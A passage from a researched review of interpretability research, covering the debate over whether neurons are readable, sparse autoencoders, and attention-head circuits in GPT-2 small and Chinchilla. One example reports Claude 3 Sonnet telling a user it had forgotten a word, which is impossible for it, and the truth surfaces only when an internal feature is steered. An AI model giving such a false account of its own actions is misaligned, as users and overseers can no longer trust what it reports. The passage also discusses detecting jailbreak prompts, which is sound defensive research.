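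Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, so one might have a single neuron for cars where a larger version had separate neurons for different kinds of car. In a more extreme test that Leiphone describes, he cut the layer with the curve detectors from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. One of the ten covered curves and rings of every orientation, which had previously taken ten curve detectors. Two covered round things, and none combined unrelated things.

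This result may not contradict the toy model, even though a shortage of space leads to packing in that model. Elhage and colleagues saw packing when features were sparse and independent, but when features occurred together and space was very tight, their networks merged them too. Curves of different orientations often occur together, for instance around the edge of a ball, so both accounts might predict merging in the squeezed layer. Squeezing later layers, where the features are rarer and less related, would distinguish between the two accounts better.

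The retrained network also differs from the one whose neurons people were trying to explain. It does show that messy neurons are not inevitable at that size. Cammarata retrained the original architecture too, and followed its least readable neurons through training. He reports that they gradually grew into neighbouring territory.

He calls this pattern recursive generalization. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would probably call it polysemantic. Under recursive generalization, each addition has a reason and the neuron's history explains the grouping, which under superposition would be close to arbitrary and therefore uninformative.

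Such explanations are risky because a person can connect almost any two things in enough steps. The "diy" example is persuasive because Cammarata says he watched neurons grow during training. If no one has looked at snapshots from training, a chain of associations is only a guess about how the neuron came to respond as it does.

### Ninety percent of what?

Cammarata makes similar claims about language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs. They do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. They report similar results for models with trillions of weights.

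In GPT-2, neurons rarely go far below zero. In Qwen3 and most other recent models, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, and the result can be strongly negative or strongly positive. Cammarata counts each sign as a separate pole, so a neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated function when negative would count as two clean poles. That is reasonable, since later layers can respond differently to each sign, but it makes the 90 percent hard to compare with the 1.7 percent from GPT-2.

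Cammarata acknowledges how much the figure depends on judgement. It changes with the threshold for counting weak activations and with what counts as a single thing. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It seemed to respond to unrelated things until the researchers noticed that the next word was often "boat", which their tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text. He advises treating the number as a rough indication.

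### Three tests from Goodfire

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), is more careful. It studies the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

They first checked how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they ablated all but the strongest 7.8 percent of activations in the chosen experts. The model's loss rose by 2.9 percent, which they call a modest effect. As a rough comparison, in the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, a 2.9 percent higher loss corresponds to a model with about 31 percent fewer weights. That law was made for older models, but it suggests that the weak activations together are still useful.

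Tigges and colleagues next asked how many roles each neuron has. They traced which earlier parts of the model drive a neuron and which later parts use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Counting modes is a better test than checking whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike, because a network may use the neuron in the same way on texts that seem unrelated to a person. Most neurons had a single mode or one that was overwhelmingly more important than the rest, though they accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

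Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

| Task, using only the description | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95 percent correct |
| Simulate strong activations token by token | Restored 73 percent of what ablation had damaged, as a share of the most that could be restored |
| Write new text to activate the neuron | Exceeded the strongest activation in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

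Telling matching passages from random text is fairly easy, since random text seldom mentions the neuron's topic. The simulation is the most demanding of the three tests because it checks a description against the neuron's role in the model. But it covers only strong activations, where the descriptions work best.

An anonymous group then checked whether the sparsity result holds elsewhere. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each one they found how many neurons it has to keep on each token if its loss is to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

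| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The 7.8 percent figure also excludes an extra expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons under the same rule, or 12 percent with all the neurons ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai had not yet checked whether this was also true of the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends less on the token.

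These counts are consistent with single neurons being readable, but they mean that nobody could explain one prediction of a large model by reading its neurons one by one, even if every neuron had a perfect label.

### Judging neurons by their output

Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, returned to neurons before Goodfire did, publishing similar findings in November 2025, almost a year before the essay. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as sparse autoencoder features, so describing a circuit with neurons does not take many more parts. They also built a method that uses gradients to trace circuits through neurons. Another advantage of neurons is that they are part of the model itself, so researchers do not have to approximate the model with a second network.

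Most studies had labelled a neuron by the texts that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation, so its output may be simpler to describe than the texts that activate it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", but an automatic description of when the neuron is active does not mention the name.

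Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) had introduced in July. The lens estimates how a small change at a middle layer would affect the words the model is inclined to produce, averaged over many texts. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

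That result is more direct evidence about superposition than a count of tidy labels. If one neuron represented both cats and cars, it would add something about cars whenever a cat activated it, and other neurons would have to cancel the error. Shone and Dunlap rarely found such stray concepts. The finding is only as reliable as the lens, though, which is tied to words and so may miss contributions that have no obvious word. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the text add a lot of noise to the average, and describe an improved lens that discards most of it.

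Shone and Dunlap answered two other objections to using neurons for interpretability. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. And a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when it is moved to another layer. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used neurons to detect harmful text. Neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

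### The critics

Cammarata's essay got an enthusiastic reception online, but several established researchers were unimpressed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) paraphrases their replies to MIT Technology Review. Christopher Potts said the essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

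Potts made his comment before the companion paper came out, and "hunch" now seems too harsh for the claims about language models. Hilton's objection holds up better. His 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A label such as "V shapes" describes what a neuron responds to, but not how the network computes that response or uses the result. Nanda and colleagues could replace most of the modular addition network's neurons with formulas without hurting its performance, but nobody has come close to doing that in a large language model.

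Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said that the essay offers no complete solution and leaves open how much combinations of neurons matter. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. testingthewaters (2026) also points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders cannot tell whether the findings apply to commercial models with unpublished designs.

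### What would decide it

Considering the residual stream and the neurons separately resolves part of the dispute. The residual stream of a language model almost certainly holds more features than it has dimensions, and the 2026 studies contain no evidence against this. It is still unclear whether unrelated features also share MLP neurons because networks have too few of them.

In late November, inneratom-ai promised a labelling study of the 90 percent claim. Such a study could settle how common mixed neurons are if the researchers draw neurons at random, fix in advance what counts as one job, and include weak activations. The people who judge the labels shouldn't know whether each item is a neuron, a random direction or a neuron from an untrained network. Heap and colleagues showed that random networks easily yield describable items, so a figure of 90 percent means little without such a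 comparison.

The two explanations also predict that different things will share a neuron. If neurons are overloaded because of superposition, those things should mostly be ones that rarely occur together, and retraining from new random weights should often group them differently. If recursive generalization is the cause, a researcher with early snapshots of a neuron should be able to predict what it will respond to later. A correct prediction would be far better evidence than a plausible explanation made afterwards.

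A single well-documented circuit would help the other side if it showed a feature spread over neurons that mainly do other things, later neurons that recover it from the combination, and ablations that break the recovery. If neurons are as readable as Goodfire believes, researchers should eventually be able to replace thousands of them at once with simulations based on their descriptions, including weak activations, and measure how much worse the model becomes. Tigges and colleagues' 73 percent is for simulating one neuron at a time, and small errors in thousands of neurons could add up.

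## Sparse autoencoders: from a one-layer model to commercial ones

If a network stores its features in overlapping directions, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did, a researcher who knows the directions can work out which few features add up to a given activation. Nobody knows the directions in a real network, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to find them. Anthropic's team published results for a one-layer language model in October 2023 and, less than eight months later, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models.

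### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder of an SAE turns an activation vector x into a longer list of coefficients f, one for each item in its dictionary. The decoder then uses the coefficients to rebuild x:

f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one item, and b_e and b_d are constants. Training minimises

L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ_i f_i

averaged over a very large number of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises large coefficients, so that most of them end up at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. The columns of W_d all have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by making the columns long and the coefficients tiny.

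To see what the penalty does, suppose a network with two-number activations stores three features in a triangle of directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). If only the second feature is active, with strength 2, the activation is (−1, 1.73). An encoder with these directions as its weights and its constants set to zero computes −1, 2 and −1. The ReLU turns these into f = (0, 2, 0), and the decoder recovers the activation by doubling d₂.

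But the three directions add up to zero, so f = (1, 3, 1) also rebuilds the activation, and so does (5, 7, 5). A dictionary with more items than dimensions always allows infinitely many such solutions. The penalty selects (0, 2, 0) because its coefficients add up to 2 instead of 5 or 17.

The penalty also makes coefficients systematically too small, an effect researchers call shrinkage. With λ = 0.4 and a true strength of 2, for example, the loss is lowest when the coefficient is 1.8.

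This simple encoder also fails when too many features are active. If features 1 and 2 both have strength 1, it gives each of them only 0.5. More powerful methods for finding sparse solutions exist, but the Anthropic team worried that they might recover features the network itself could not access. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as an MLP layer, so the features it finds are more likely to be ones that later layers can use.

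### The one-layer model

The team first tried to train language models without superposition, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why they gave up. Suppose that four situations, A to D, are equally common and each calls for a different next token. A model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty but must split its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for a loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Responding to two situations therefore gives a lower loss, even without superposition. The team also trained models in which neurons typically activated one at a time, and these neurons still responded to unrelated things.

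The example also points to a limit of SAEs, which can separate features that a network has mixed together only if the network's activations for them differ. This neuron has the same value for A and B, so no dictionary could separate them.

The one-layer transformer had 512 neurons in its MLP layer. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on 8 billion activation vectors from that layer and examined most closely one with 4,096 items. They set aside 168 items that were never active in a large sample and 292 that were active on fewer than one in a million examples.

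One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, then scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. He gave each a score of up to 14, based on how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the texts that activated the feature or neuron and the tokens it made more likely. He judged examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many neurons look interpretable only at their strongest activations. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not guess what it represented, and the median feature scored 12. These were one co-author's judgements of 162 features and neurons, but the scoring was blind, so bias can hardly explain so large a gap.

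Bricken and colleagues checked a few features more thoroughly. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens on which one feature was active, and 98 percent of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron was similar, and the closest responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Holding such features at high values made the model write text that fitted their descriptions. This result matters because an SAE is trained only on activations, not on what the network does with them afterwards.

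When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79 percent of the reduction in loss that the MLP layer provided. An SAE with 131,072 features kept 94.5 percent.

The toy model had led the researchers to try dictionaries, but its picture of superposition was partly wrong. Feature directions mostly spread out evenly in the toy networks, whereas in the language model they formed clusters of related features. Bricken and colleagues suspect that this is mainly because related features have similar effects on the next token, a factor the toy model left out.

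Others found much the same. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues worked on the method in parallel and tested it on a six-layer model in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024). Neel Nanda trained an SAE on another one-layer model and reported that a significant fraction of its features were interpretable. Only 4 percent of the SAE's directions corresponded well to a single neuron, while 92 percent were spread over more than ten.

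### Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues predicted that much of interpretability would now depend on engineering and scale, which large AI companies are good at. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, accordingly treated the SAE as one more thing to scale. They found that its loss fell as a power law in the computation spent on it, much as Kaplan and colleagues had found for language models, and used this to choose how long to train. They applied three SAEs to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet:

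| Items in the dictionary | Never active in 10 million tokens | Items for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 |
| 4 million | 35% | 2 |
| 34 million | 65% | 11 |

On a typical token, fewer than 300 items were active. One item in the largest dictionary responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge, including in Chinese, Russian and Greek, and to photographs of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers fixed this item at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

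That value is far outside the normal range, so the demonstration shows that the feature is related to the bridge but not how the model ordinarily uses it. Experiments with computer code are more informative. One feature was active on many kinds of programming error, such as misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not on misspellings in ordinary English. Setting it to a high value made the model invent an error message for correct code. A strongly negative value made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without the fault. Another feature was active on functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. Forcing it on made the model report that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3.

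Most of these features were also new discoveries. In a random sample, 82 percent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their dictionaries were incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had items for only about 60 percent of them. More common concepts were more likely to have their own items. They estimated that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion active items. They thought that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computation than training the model itself.

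A more basic problem was that nobody knows what the right dictionary is, so the researchers could measure the loss precisely without knowing whether a lower loss meant a better description of the model. They also suspected that networks spread some features over several layers, so an SAE trained on one layer could not fully capture them.

### Splitting, absorption and instability

The San Francisco items are an example of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one item with several narrower ones. This first appeared in the one-layer model, where a dictionary of 512 items had one for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 items had three, and one of 16,384 had many more. One of the largest dictionaries had over a hundred items that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts.

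Bricken and colleagues thought splitting might work like zooming in on a map, which would make it tolerable. But it still leaves researchers unable to say how many features a model has. If "San Francisco" is one feature or eleven depending on the dictionary, at least part of the division comes from the SAE.

Feature absorption, in which a narrow item represents part of what a broader item should, causes more trouble. Suppose a network represents every dog as the sum of an "animal" direction and a "dog" direction at right angles to it, both with strength 1. A dictionary with one item for each direction reconstructs this with two coefficients of 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary whose "dog" item points halfway between the two directions needs only one coefficient, of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second dictionary has a lower penalty because its coefficient total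 is smaller. Its "animal" item is then inactive on dogs, so anyone who used that item to detect animals would miss every dog.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, list absorption as one of the flaws that keep SAEs from finding a model's true concepts, if such concepts exist. They see some progress in Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries together and require each smaller one to reconstruct the model's activations on its own.

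An SAE's results also depend on chance. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers from different random starts and an SAE on each. For each feature in the first SAE, they found the most correlated feature in the second. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons, so features were more reproducible than neurons but still varied between runs. Because both the transformers and the SAEs differed, the variation could have come from either or both.

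Finally, SAEs don't fully reconstruct a model's activations. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 percent of the variance in its activations, so up to about a third may be missing. This loss may matter, because the DeepMind team found evidence that the missing part contains useful information rather than just random noise.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported on detecting harmful user requests from a model's activations, a task that anyone can describe without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs were a real advance, they should make something possible that was not easy before, or at least come close to the best simple method.

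They used Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts. The harmful prompts came from a standard set of dangerous requests and the harmless ones from ordinary instructions. To make detection harder, they added jailbreaks, which are worded to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also added harmless tasks involving dangerous-looking text, such as counting its words.

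The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that the detectors had not encountered. Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to do well on these prompts because a detector built from a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts than one that uses every number in the activation.

The simple method, a linear probe on the raw activations, was nearly perfect on both familiar and new kinds of prompts. A detector using the single best SAE feature could not even fit the training set. With about 20 features, it fitted the training set and worked on similar prompts but did distinctly worse on new kinds. The team suspected that its SAEs, trained on general text, lacked features specific to conversations. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

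They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. This probe did significantly worse on the new kinds of prompts, so the reconstruction had probably lost information about harmful intent. This result is stronger evidence against SAEs than the failure of the 20-item detector, because it does not depend on choosing the right items.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge several possible explanations for the other results. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE could be correct and the probe could be using a useful mixture of many concepts. They may also have been wrong to expect that fewer concepts would generalise better, which is a claim about classifiers in general more than about SAEs. But these explanations don't help someone who needs a detector, and the linear probe worked while using little compute.

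One such failure would not have changed the team's priorities, but others had obtained similar results. Smith and colleagues cite negative findings by Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, Farrell and colleagues on removing knowledge from a model, and Wu and colleagues on steering a model's behaviour (the AxBench benchmark, 2025). The positive results that included a fair comparison mostly concerned simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a search pattern used by programmers). The team decided to give fundamental research on SAEs lower priority.

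Researchers had largely judged SAEs by other standards until then. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* argues that most studies measured proxies such as reconstruction error, and that few had rigorously compared SAEs with simple baselines. Smith and colleagues also criticise the usual practice of averaging interpretability scores over randomly chosen items, because it gives little weight to a few items that are active very often. For example, a dictionary might have 9,900 clear items, each active on one token in a thousand, and 100 meaningless ones, each active on half of all tokens. It would count as 99 percent interpretable, but about 10 clear items and 50 meaningless ones would be active on a typical token.

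### Looking for what nobody expected

Templeton and colleagues had also compared SAE items with simple directions, and had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They computed each direction by subtracting the model's activations on examples without a concept from its activations on examples with it. They could not interpret these directions and could seldom use them to steer the model, even where an SAE item worked. But they had only a handful of examples for each concept, while Smith and colleagues had thousands. An SAE may therefore be useful only when labels are scarce.

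The best argument for SAEs is that they can help researchers find concepts they had not thought of and so had no labels for. The three base64 features are a small example. One responded mostly to letters and another to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encoded readable text, which nobody would have built a probe for.

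In an example from Templeton and colleagues that is closer to safety, a user asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. The model replied that it had, which is impossible for a transformer while the word is still in its input. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When the researchers raised that feature's value, the model's reply included the word and an explanation that it could not really forget it. The researchers say they might not have thought to look for this concept.

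They make the same point about Othello-GPT, where researchers first missed the simple representation of the board because they had labelled discs as black or white. An SAE doesn't depend on such labels, but it may still miss the representation. They cite a report by Robert Aizi in which SAEs found only 9 of 180 features of the Othello board.

The DeepMind team found a use for SAEs even in its negative study. SAE items revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets, which a detector could have used as a shortcut. The team removed these differences, which probably helped the linear probe too. Smith and colleagues remain hopeful that SAEs can help investigate puzzling failures, audit models and generate hypotheses about collections of text.

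Discovery is easier than detection in that it can tolerate many misses, as long as a second method checks whatever turns up. A detector has to be active every time the concept is present, and SAE items are bad at this, partly because of absorption. Templeton and colleagues could show that their clearest items were specific, meaning that strong activity implied the concept, but found it much harder to measure how often the items missed it.

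SAEs are still not necessarily the best tool for discovery. According to Smith and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues showed that simpler methods could be about as good at finding accidental patterns in data. SAEs plausibly have an advantage, but the published examples are mostly anecdotes, with no count of what a simpler search would have found in the same time.

### Features that are curves

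By late 2026, researchers had developed many variants of the SAE. Newer tools called transcoders predict a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding its activations, which makes them more useful for tracing circuits. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed unused items, duplicates, splitting, absorption and differences between random seeds as failure modes of SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues had already shown that three of four SAE designs recovered fewer than a tenth of the known directions in artificial data. Other researchers had gone back to studying neurons.

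Some of these failures might have a common cause. An SAE represents each feature as a straight direction with a single strength, but a feature could be a curve or a surface. Bricken and colleagues called such features manifolds in 2023 and suggested that they might explain why splitting continues. Templeton and colleagues also thought it quite plausible that such features exist. The number helix in GPT-J is a good candidate for one, since it includes circles and causal tests support it.

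Suppose a feature is a circle of radius 1, and an SAE covers it with n evenly spaced items, of which one is active at a time. A point halfway between two items is 180/n degrees from each, so the squared error there is

sin²(180°/n)

With 10 items, this error is 9.5 percent of the activation's squared length, and with 20 items it is 2.4 percent. Each doubling cuts the error to roughly a quarter, so a larger dictionary can always reduce it further by splitting the circle more finely. If all positions on the circle are equally common, rotating the whole set of items doesn't change the loss. Two SAEs with different random starts could then find quite different but equally good items for the same circle.

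The missing curve detectors that Gorton found in InceptionV1 also fit this picture. A curve's orientation varies around a circle, so there may be no fixed number of curve detectors to find.

This explanation would not cover the "animal" and "dog" example, where absorption happens without any curves. It would also be hard to use. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix because they already suspected circles and fitted them directly. An ordinary SAE would return a list of separate items for particular numbers, and someone would still have to notice that their directions form a circle.

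## Circuits in language models: from GPT-2 small to Claude

A dictionary of features lists what a network represents, but not how the network gets from one feature to the next. To find that out, researchers look for circuits. Before they had usable dictionaries for language models, they described circuits in terms of attention heads. The best-known circuit of this kind is in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

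### John, Mary and 26 attention heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI). They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. The model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, a difference that makes a name about 35 times as probable.

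A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the other. Wang and colleagues found heads that do roughly this:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads get the same information by attending to "went", where previous-token heads have noted that "John" came just before.
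2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and pick up this record. They write it into the queries of the name-mover heads, which then pay less attention to "John".
3. Also at "to", the name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, raising its logit.

The record contains both the name to avoid and its position, but the position has more effect. The heads therefore pass information partly by giving a word's position in the sentence instead of copying the word.

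To find these heads, the researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one head sends to particular later parts of the model. The replacement activations came from sentences of the same form with three different names. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped sharply, the path mattered. The researchers then checked what each head did. For example, when they passed the vectors for names through the name-mover heads' output weights, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

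Two other heads did the opposite and lowered the logit of whichever name they attended to. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads began copying the name instead. They selected eight of these and called them backup name movers. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Backup heads are a problem for ablation experiments in general, because a part can do important work and still seem unnecessary when removed.

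The circuit has 26 heads, including the backup heads. It contains no MLP layers, which the researchers hardly studied. The model still worked when they removed any single MLP layer except the first, but failed when they removed all the later ones together.

### Three tests for a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests of whether a circuit explains a behaviour. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, 3.56, and F(C) is the average difference when only circuit C works normally. To measure F(C), they replaced the activations of everything outside C with averages over the three-name sentences. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps what the sentences have in common, such as their grammar.

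The faithfulness test compares F(C) with F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 percent of the model's performance.

The completeness test removes the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the model. If the circuit includes everything that matters, the gap |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should stay small for every K. A circuit without backup heads would fail, since removing the name movers would hurt its performance far more than the full model's. The 26-head circuit did well when the researchers chose K at random or removed one type of head at a time. But when they searched for sets that made the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference. These sets mixed several types of head, and nobody could say what they had in common.

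The minimality test checks whether each head matters, at least after some others are removed. Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of its original value, though some changed it by only slightly more.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so by that test alone it would be the better explanation. Removing whole types of head showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the search for damaging sets of heads found similarly large gaps in both circuits. The 26 heads are therefore a good partial account, and the published scores make its incompleteness unusually clear.

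The account also predicted that a model that works by avoiding repeated names would make mistakes if the right name were repeated too. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, compared with only 0.4 percent when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

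### How the score depends on the ablation

The IOI circuit became the most studied circuit in any language model, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task as a benchmark. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examined how much the circuit's 87 percent faithfulness score depended on the details of the test.

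The circuit's score depended heavily on how the ablation was done. Wang and colleagues had described connections between heads but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, keeping the original token positions, the median score was well over 100 percent, so the circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Scores fell when Miller and colleagues used replacement activations from single three-name sentences instead of averages, or when they ignored the circuit's token positions.

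Even the order of averaging and calculating percentages affects the circuit's score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100 percent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average 137.5 percent. Wang and colleagues had averaged the logit differences first, which gives lower scores for the IOI circuit. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore average 87 percent and still behave quite differently from the model on many prompts.

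Miller and colleagues then examined Tracr's compiled networks, including the one that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary if its activation is replaced with one from another input, because nothing changes, but essential if the activation is set to zero, because the positions are lost. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had looked imperfect on these networks because researchers had defined the correct circuits by zeroing activations, while the methods replaced them with activations from other inputs. Once both used the same kind of replacement, all three methods could recover the circuits perfectly.

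Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. For IOI, zeroing activations tests for everything the model needs, including whatever makes it produce a name at all, while replacing them with averages tests only how it chooses between the names. This is a good reason to distrust a faithfulness score reported without its ablation method. It casts less doubt on the broad description of the IOI circuit, because the evidence for what the heads do also includes where they attend and what they copy.

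### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, so Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same kind of analysis on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights and 5,120 attention heads. They studied multiple-choice questions with answers labelled A to D, from a standard test of general knowledge. Smaller versions of the model could not do this:

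| Model size (weights) | Correct when choosing the letter | Correct when scored on the answer's text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model could identify some correct answers but could not match them to their letters. Lieberum and colleagues studied this matching step in Chinchilla, not how Chinchilla retrieves the facts.

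They first calculated how much each head and MLP layer directly raised the logit of the correct letter. Just 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, accounted for 80 percent of the total positive effect. When they patched the activations of all 45 from one question into another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer. The old methods therefore worked on a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small, at least for finding the parts closest to the output.

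The most interesting heads were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the right label and copy it. A label comes before its answer in the text, so the vector at "B" contains no information about answer B. The correct letter heads probably rely on earlier heads that attend to the content of the correct answer and move information about it to the end of the prompt.

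Lieberum and colleagues investigated what information the correct letter heads use. They could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions. The keys for the four labels formed the corners of a tetrahedron. The differences between four points and their average always fit in three dimensions, so the number of dimensions is less informative than the finding that the heads performed as well without the remaining variation.

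The researchers guessed that these dimensions stood for "the Nth item in a list" and changed the prompts to test this. Changing the punctuation or removing the introduction made little difference. When they replaced A to D with random letters, however, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. When they used the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads apparently use both a general representation of list position and something specific to the letters A to D.

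This failure matters because a name such as "correct letter head" suggests a rule that should work for any labels. Someone who tested the heads only on ordinary questions would have no reason to doubt that rule. Lieberum and colleagues wrote the heads' algorithm as a few lines of code, but warned that the code would not predict what the heads do with odd labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

### The same circuit across training and size

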